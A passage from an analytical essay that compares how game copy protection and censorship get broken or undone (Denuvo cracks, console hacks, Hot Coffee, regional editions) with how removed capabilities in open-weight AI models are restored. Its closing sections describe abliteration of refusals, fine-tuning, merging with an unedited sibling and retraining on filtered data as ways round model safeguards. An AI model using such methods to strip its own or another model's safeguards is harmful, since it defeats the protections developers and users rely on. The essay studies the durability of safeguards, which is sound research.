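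Volckmann said he used "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", according to TweakTown. If the date of a crack is mostly luck, cracked and uncracked games of the same age should otherwise be similar, so a revenue gap between them is probably due to piracy. He used Steam reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales.

According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a game cracked in its first week lost about 20 per cent of its revenue, one cracked after six weeks lost about 5 per cent, and one cracked after twelve weeks lost practically nothing. Slashdot gives an average loss of 19 per cent over the first twelve weeks, whereas heise online's *Games* reports an average of 15 per cent and a median of 20.

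The crack dates may not be entirely random, because crackers choose their targets. If they start with the most wanted games, early cracks will be more common among big releases, which may sell differently from other games for reasons unrelated to piracy. Reviews and player counts are also only rough measures of sales. But the pattern is plausible, since a crack can't take away sales already made.

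For a game that would earn $10 million without a crack, the estimates imply a loss of $2 million from a crack in the first week and $500,000 from one after six weeks. Six weeks of protection would therefore be worth about $1.5 million. Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might even gain sales from customers who strongly dislike it. Some publishers already remove it, and Square Enix often does so about six months after release to stop paying for the licence, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

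By autumn 2026, even the first weeks after a game's release were no longer reliably protected. InternetUA reports that crackers defeated the protection on six well-known games within a single day in September. Most, like *Mortal Kombat 1* from 2023, were old enough that the cracks would have cost publishers very little, by Volckmann's estimates. Cracks of newer games are more worrying for publishers. The protection on Capcom's *Pragmata* held for about a month, and a *Lego Batman* game was cracked almost as soon as it reached Steam. A separate method of bypassing Denuvo was also spreading, though it put players' computers at risk by requiring them to switch off some of Windows' security features.

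Pirates had depended almost entirely on one cracker, known as voices38, for this work until another returned that month. Denuvo then sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports. Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a second source of cracks had shut down. The group had released bypasses for dozens of games, and a member cited legal action as a concern. The lawsuit may therefore have removed much of the world's supply of new cracks, at least for a while, but it does not affect copies already in circulation.

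### The PlayStation 3 and the withdrawal of Linux

Consoles are useful for studying why people break locks, because the same lock blocks both pirated games and legitimate uses, such as running Linux, a free operating system, or hobbyist programs, known as homebrew. Michael Steil argues in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) that people usually break a console to run Linux and homebrew, and that piracy follows because the same lock had been preventing it. The table gives his figures for six consoles.

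| Console | Year of release | Time until hacked | Motive, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux and homebrew |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux and homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Piracy and homebrew |

Consoles with better security generally lasted longer, but the GameCube had rather weak security and still took a year to hack. Steil says it lasted that long because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, which came out at the same time.

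He thinks the PlayStation 3's copy protection lasted because Sony had given hobbyists most of what they wanted. A feature called OtherOS let owners install Linux. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without it, and an April 2010 update removed it from older consoles. Owners who declined the update lost access to online services. That August a company announced a device that let the console run copied games, and in December a hacking group called fail0verflow presented a much more thorough break, which Sony could not easily repair.

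The group that broke the PS3's security said it did so because Sony had removed OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux, and denied wanting to encourage piracy (GamesIndustry.biz, *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*). It also claimed that nobody had really been trying before (The Escapist, *Hacker Group Gives Video Tour of PS3 Security System*). *Console Hacking 2010*, a slide deck by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), puts the break four years after the console's launch but only twelve months after Sony closed it to Linux. The Xbox 360's security also lasted twelve months.

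Readers of Steil's article disputed this account. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, had partly broken the console's protection in January 2010, before Sony took Linux away from existing owners. One reader said that Hotz had used OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux, and that Sony removed it to stop others from following. Steil replied that Hotz started only after the slim model had appeared without Linux. Both may be right, since the slim model's lack of Linux may have prompted Hotz's work, which may then have led Sony to remove Linux from older consoles.

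The August device is harder to explain this way because it was a commercial product whose obvious use was piracy. Several readers also doubted that anyone could have developed it in the four months since April. Another reader admitted writing a console hack for piracy and adding anti-piracy measures as cover. Hackers have legal and social reasons to say they only wanted Linux, and a forum user quoted by Sony Insider pointed out that nobody can prove their true motive.

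The timing still favours some version of Steil's explanation. According to GamesIndustry.biz, fail0verflow's break depended on a mistake in Sony's use of encryption, so exceptional engineering alone is unlikely to explain why the protection lasted four years. It probably lasted that long partly because the most capable hobbyists had little interest in breaking it.

But the PlayStation 4 shows that hobbyists don't need a grievance to hack a console. The same group first dismissed it as a "glorified PC", then changed its mind, partly because "hacking consoles is fun after all" (fail0verflow, *Console Hacking 2015*). It demonstrated Linux on the machine about two years after launch, half the time the PlayStation 3 had taken, as Dumal (2016) noted in *PlayStation 4 Cracked by Hacking Group fail0verflow*. However, the PlayStation 3 was hacked only about a year after Sony removed its Linux support,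 so withdrawing a feature that people already use may provoke them more than never offering it.

### Why the Xbox One held

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. According to TechSpot, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public, reproducible break of its hardware defences at a conference in March 2026. No other console discussed here lasted nearly as long, and there are three competing explanations for the difference.

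Microsoft attributes the Xbox One's resistance to hacking to its engineering. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, credits a custom chip and software designed on the assumption that an attacker could tamper with everything stored outside the chip. Gaasedelen largely agrees. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of his talk, describes separate layers of protection, arranged so that breaking one version of the software does not give access to later updates.

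Another explanation is that Microsoft let hobbyists run their own software. Any Xbox bought in a shop can switch into a mode for this, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. Shop-bought games do not run in that mode, so it is of little use to pirates. Input's *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features* describes how people paid a $20 fee and used the mode for homebrew and for emulators, which run games made for other machines. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recalled a talk in which a Microsoft developer called the mode a deliberate deterrent to hacking. This account relies on the commenter's memory, but the mode's design fits it well.

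The console may have gone unhacked for so long because few people cared to hack it. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that its games were available on PC, so pirates and cheaters could go there instead. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, similarly describes the console as a low priority for hackers for years. Users may likewise not bother to restore a capability removed from one AI model if a rival model never lost it.

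The PlayStation 4 came out in the same month, had no such developer mode and offered more exclusive games. All three explanations predict that it would fall much sooner, as it did, so comparing the two consoles can't show which explanation is right. The details of the 2026 break suggest that the engineering mattered. Gaasedelen, a specialist, attacked the hardware itself, and according to the commenter who remembered Microsoft's talk, the method works only on the original 2013 model. It also requires physical work on each console, so it does not spread the way a copied film does. Someone would have to manufacture and distribute chips for an old console with few exclusive games.

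Lack of demand can explain why nobody hurried to break the Xbox One, but it did not protect the console indefinitely. By 2026 there was hardly any practical reason to break it, but the conference summary suggests another kind of reason, remarking that "unhackable" had begun to sound like a challenge. The difficulty of the lock was part of its appeal for at least one very skilled person.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

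In October 2026 hackers broke the latest PlayStation 5 software less than three weeks after its release (Antipov, 2026, *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*). They could not yet extract protected game files, which limited the break's use for piracy. Two days later, Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reported that somebody had broken into the Nintendo Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. That opened the way to homebrew and altered games, with some limitations.

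AI reduces the skill and time needed to look for weaknesses, which was most of the work of breaking a console. It can also help defenders. *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (Zwiezen, 2026) describes a popular hacker who threatened to quit after people using AI reported an important bug to Sony. The dispute put a planned version of Linux for newer PlayStation 5 consoles in doubt. Hobbyists were still trying to get Linux onto a PlayStation sixteen years after Sony removed OtherOS.

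*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new Xbox Labs division is embracing AI-assisted modification of games and consoles. If locks become easy to break, giving hobbyists a permitted way to modify their consoles and games may be one of the few defences left, though it will not satisfy anyone who wants free games.

### Whether a lock that will fail is worth having

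Biddle and colleagues thought that stronger protection could reduce sales, because it makes the song people pay for less useful than a free pirated copy. They advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and price. They also noted that people had refused to upgrade to new versions of programs when those versions came with copy protection. Many Stable Diffusion users similarly stayed with the version that could still draw nudes.

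Their advice and Volckmann's results are compatible, because songs and games earn money on different schedules. If a song sells evenly for ten years, twelve weeks of protection cover about 2 per cent of its sales. For a new game, the same twelve weeks cover nearly all the revenue that piracy threatens. A publisher's gain from a lock that holds for *t* weeks is roughly

R [L(0) − L(t)] − F − D,

where R is what the game would earn without a crack, L(t) is the share of that revenue lost to a crack in week t, F is the fee for the lock, and D is the profit lost from customers whom the lock puts off. With the $10 million game and a crack after six weeks, the first part is $1.5 million. With a crack on release day it is zero, and the publisher has paid to annoy its customers.

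D is the hardest part to estimate. RSM's *Studie* mentions research suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it, but a lower rating does not necessarily mean a lost sale. Locks can also provoke attacks from people who would otherwise have left them alone. Felix Domke, who had worked on breaking the Xbox 360, wrote under Steil's article that a company can avoid much of the momentum behind hacking by allowing homebrew. Hobbyists who only want to run Linux may spend months breaking a lock that also stops piracy, and once they succeed, pirates can reuse their work.

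## Censored video games: restoring what was switched off, cut or never made

Censorship changes a game's contents, whereas copy protection only controls who can use it, so censorship is closer to what an AI developer does when removing nudity or hazardous biology from a model. Publishers usually censor a game to satisfy a ratings board or the law of one country, and players sometimes undo it. How hard that is depends largely on whether the missing scene is still on the disc they bought, exists only in an edition sold abroad, or is something they have to make themselves.

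Nobody seems to have counted how often players restore censored games. The best-documented cases are scandals, and an edited game that players accepted rarely made the news.

### Scenes that were still on the disc

Rockstar Games released *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in October 2004. Rockstar's president, Sam Houser, had wanted explicit sex scenes in the game. Internal emails quoted in Simon Parkin's *Who spilled Hot Coffee?* (2012) show that he gave way because a colleague warned him that an "Adults Only" rating would traditionally rule out about 80 per cent of the company's sales channels. The release was then about two months away, and the scenes were so entangled with the rest of the program that Houser thought deleting them was too risky. Rockstar made them inaccessible but left them on the disc.

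The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates games in the United States, rated the game "Mature", for players 17 and over. The board relied on a questionnaire and video footage from the publisher. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), the board did not ask in its published rules about content that players could reach only by changing the code.

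That December, hobbyists who modify games (modders) found animations with sexual names in the PlayStation 2 version. By about March, Patrick Wildenborg, a Dutch software engineer, had concluded that the scenes probably still worked and that a single setting blocked them. The group could not test this on a console. They kept quiet until the PC version came out because they feared Rockstar would remove the scenes if it heard about them.

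The PC version went on sale in the United States on 7 June 2005. Wildenborg didn't own a copy, so he altered a file that an American modder had sent him. Fifteen minutes after returning it, he received a video of the working scene. On 9 June he published the modification as "Hot Coffee". An update two days later added nudity, using artwork that was also on the disc. Console players could access the same scenes within weeks.

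The two-day figure is a little misleading because the modders had been studying the files for six months. The PlayStation 2 disc held the same scenes, but players couldn't access them for about eight months because the console was harder to modify.

Wildenborg told Parkin that Hot Coffee was downloaded well over a million times in four weeks. That is his own figure, and nobody knows how many different people downloaded it. *San Andreas* eventually sold more than 21.5 million copies across all platforms, so most buyers probably never saw the scenes. But on 20 July the ESRB revoked the game's rating, and Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two, agreed not to contest a change to "Adults Only". Most retailers then refused to stock the game, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006).

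When the FTC announced a settlement in June 2006, it reported that Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million. The commission had accused the companies of deceiving customers by advertising the "Mature" rating without disclosing what else was on the disc. The settlement imposed no fine, as GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* notes. It required the companies to disclose any content relevant to a game's rating and to set up a system for reviewing all of that content. Each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $11,000.

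Rockstar had first blamed hackers for the scenes. For weeks Take-Two's executives denied that the company's programmers were responsible, then admitted it on the day the game received its new rating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hidden Sex Scenes Spark Furor Over Video Game*.

A similar dispute followed over the fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*. In May 2006 the ESRB (2006) raised its rating from "Teen" to "Mature", partly because of blood and gore that the board had not fully seen, and partly because players could use an outside tool to make female characters topless. The board said the finished topless artwork was already on the PC disc. Game Developer's *Bethesda Issues Statement On Oblivion Re-Rating* reports the publisher's reply that the game contained no nudity unless a third party modified it, and that modders had used the tool to create a partly nude figure and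 add it. The two sides disagreed about whether the modders had uncovered the nudity or made it, and people have the same argument about AI models when a capability appears after fine-tuning.

Rockstar's violent game *Manhunt 2* originally received an "Adults Only" rating. The company then covered the most brutal killings with visual effects, leaving the killings themselves in the game, and got a "Mature" rating instead. It released the game on 31 October 2007, and TechNewsWorld reported that hackers removed some of the effects less than a day later.

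Few players seem to have used the altered version of *Manhunt 2*. They first had to get round their console's security, and the ESRB (2007) said that the vast majority had not done so. It also said that the altered game did not fully match the original "Adults Only" version. The board had an interest in playing the matter down and gave no figures, but the obstacle was real. The censorship itself had almost no durability, but it probably survived among most of the game's players because of the console's security, which was not designed to protect it.

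### Editions sold in another country

*Carmageddon* (1997) is a driving game that rewards players for running over pedestrians. That May, it became the first game that the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) refused to certify. Its publisher, SCi, replaced the pedestrians with zombies and released that version on 20 June. Green (1997) reported in *Banned* that it went to number one in the charts.

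The board had objected that the game offered the pleasure of killing for kicks, and green blood seems unlikely to have changed that. GamesRadar's *Banned in Europe* calls the edited version "still the same game at heart". The edit evidently didn't bother buyers much, although publicity about the ban must have helped sales.

Players who did mind knew what they were missing, because the uncensored game was on sale elsewhere. Even Australia, usually strict, allowed it with red blood, according to The Register's *Antique Code Show* (2012). The British edition differed mainly in its colours, and a later patch restored the originals, according to the games database MobyGames. A fan-written history, Fandom's *Carmageddon (series)*, says that a "Blood Patch" appeared online during the ten months of SCi's appeal against the ban. Neither MobyGames nor Fandom gives a date or a number of downloads, so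 one can say only that restoration took less than ten months.

The appeal then made the patch unnecessary. It overturned the ban on condition that the game had a parental lock, according to the BBFC's own history. Britain went from removing the content for everyone to restricting who could see it, which is roughly like going from filtering a model's training data to checking the age of its users.

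German authorities could stop shops from openly displaying or advertising violent games, so publishers often released milder editions in Germany. In *Carmageddon*, for example, robots replaced the pedestrians. Players could often restore the full version with a patch, but they could also order an uncut German-language edition from Austria. As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, many people didn't need to repair the version they disliked because they could use another one.

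Importing was riskier in Australia. Until 2013 the country had no adults-only rating for games, so a game judged too strong for fifteen-year-olds could not legally be sold. Customs officers could seize imported copies, and importers faced fines of up to A$110,000, depending on the number of copies. The original version of *Left 4 Dead 2*, a 2009 zombie shooting game from the American company Valve, was barred from sale, so Valve released a toned-down Australian edition in which, among other changes, dead zombies vanished instead of piling up.

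Australians who wanted the gore therefore had more reason to restore it at home than Germans did. How many did so is unknown. In 2014, after Australia introduced an adult rating, the authorities approved the original version. As with *Carmageddon*, the censorship officially ended because a rule or decision changed, regardless of what players had done in the meantime.

### Scenes that fans had to make

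Fans can add a scene the publisher never made if the game already contains enough to build on, even though they have nothing to unlock and no foreign edition to copy. Before Hot Coffee, Wildenborg had modified an earlier *Grand Theft Auto* game so that its garage held forty cars instead of four. The game had never had a larger garage, but players could already store cars in the existing one, so he only had to extend that feature.

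In February 2020 modders published a sex scene for Rockstar's *Red Dead Redemption 2*. Reporters compared it to Hot Coffee, but there is no sign that Rockstar had hidden such a scene in this game. Rockstar sent the modders a legal demand to withdraw it. They denied breaking any rules, but the mod soon disappeared from the site that hosted it.

Fan-made content is hard to judge as a restoration because there is no original to compare it with. A new scene succeeds if players like it, even if it barely resembles what the publisher would have made. Making one also takes more work than changing a setting, since someone has to put together the animation, the sound and the code that runs them.

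### Publishers who want the content back

Some publishers help players undo the censorship. According to GamesRadar, the home version of *The House of the Dead*, a shooting game, came with green blood and a cheat code that turned it red or blue. The game looked acceptable as sold, but anyone who knew the code could restore the red blood.

Rockstar had considered something similar for *San Andreas*. Before the PC release, it planned to sell the game with a "Mature" rating and later offer an "Adults Only" patch that would unlock the sex scenes. Modders unlocked them first. Four days after discovering Hot Coffee, Houser told the game's producer that he hoped it would cause no problems, "as it's pretty cool".

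Some publishers of visual novels, which are illustrated stories that the player reads and sometimes steers, routinely sell a version without sex scenes on Steam and offer the missing scenes as a separate download on their own websites. This lets them reach Steam's customers without losing adults who want the full story. Players can restore the scenes in a few minutes and get exactly what the writers intended. Counting these games as failed removals would be misleading, because the publishers only meant to keep the scenes off Steam.

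Stability AI took much the same position on Stable Diffusion 2.0, but left the work to users. Its founder told them that they could fine-tune explicit content back in.

### Games and model weights compared

Hot Coffee resembles knowledge that unlearning has suppressed but not erased, because restoring either one only requires undoing whatever blocks it. The comparison fits refusals even better. Abliteration suppresses one internal signal, much as Wildenborg changed one setting, and in both cases people who downloaded the result didn't need the skill it took to make it.

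The ESRB's response to Hot Coffee may also be useful for AI. It began requiring publishers to remove finished but locked content from the disc or disclose it, so that a rating would cover everything a buyer received, including content that didn't appear in normal play. The equivalent for an open-weight model would be a test of whether retraining restores what was removed, which developers seldom publish.

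A censored regional edition resembles an edited model whose unedited sibling is also available. A player can copy the missing files from the foreign edition, and a model's user can merge the two models. But merging is much less precise. Suppose the edited model's weights are

θ₀ + R + I,

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the unedited sibling, R for the changes that removed the capability and I for unrelated improvements. Averaging the two models gives

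θ₀ + ½R + ½I.

This halves both the removal and the improvements. Either one's effect on behaviour could still be more or less than half of what it was, so the user has to experiment with different proportions. If none of the improvements are worth having, using the sibling is simpler. If the developer trained the two models separately, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, averaging is unlikely to work at all.

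Filtered training data resembles a scene that the publisher never made, because somebody has to supply what is missing, as lodestones did with five million pictures for Chroma. Nudity is easier to add to a model than to a game, since a modder must build each scene, while someone training a model collects examples and runs the training program on them. That ease doesn't extend to hazardous biology, because an answer about a pathogen has to be correct, while a fan-made scene only has to please people.

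Publishers can also restore a restriction in ways that AI developers can't. Rockstar released a patch that stopped Hot Coffee from working, as TechSpot's *No More Hot Coffee patch released* reports, and then a new edition without the scenes. The patch was optional, so it mainly helped people who had never wanted the scenes, and the old discs still worked. Publishers have much more control when a game depends on their servers, because they can refuse to connect an altered copy. AI developers have no such control over released weights, and if they release a corrected model, users can keep running the old one.

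Censored content can get out even when the publisher is able to repair the game. In 2021 Rockstar took the PC version of a *Grand Theft Auto* collection off sale two days after its general release to remove files it had included by mistake. Some people who examined the files said they included the Hot Coffee code, sixteen years after the scandal over it.

Restored games also tend to be closer to the original than restored models are. Hot Coffee showed players the scenes that Rockstar's staff had programmed, although these were unfinished. Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 seems to have got more facts wrong than the original did. Game patches can be incomplete too, as with *Manhunt 2*.

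People who modify AI models often face fewer legal obstacles than people who modify games. Breaking a console's security to run an altered game may be illegal even if the player owns both, and the game's licence may forbid modification. Many open-weight licences expressly allow fine-tuning, so Perplexity could advertise its version of R1 and lodestones could ask for donations. Some uses of a restored model are serious crimes, such as making sexual images of children, but the retraining itself is often lawful. A company can therefore restore a model openly and fund the work from its ordinary budget, while few companies would risk doing the same with a game console.

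Adding unrelated content to a game, such as extra cars, doesn't restore a scene or character that the publisher deleted. But a model can recover suppressed material when it is trained on something else, as with the guns that returned after training on pictures of a dog. A user may therefore undo a removal accidentally, which hardly ever happens with a game and seems less likely with a model trained on filtered data.
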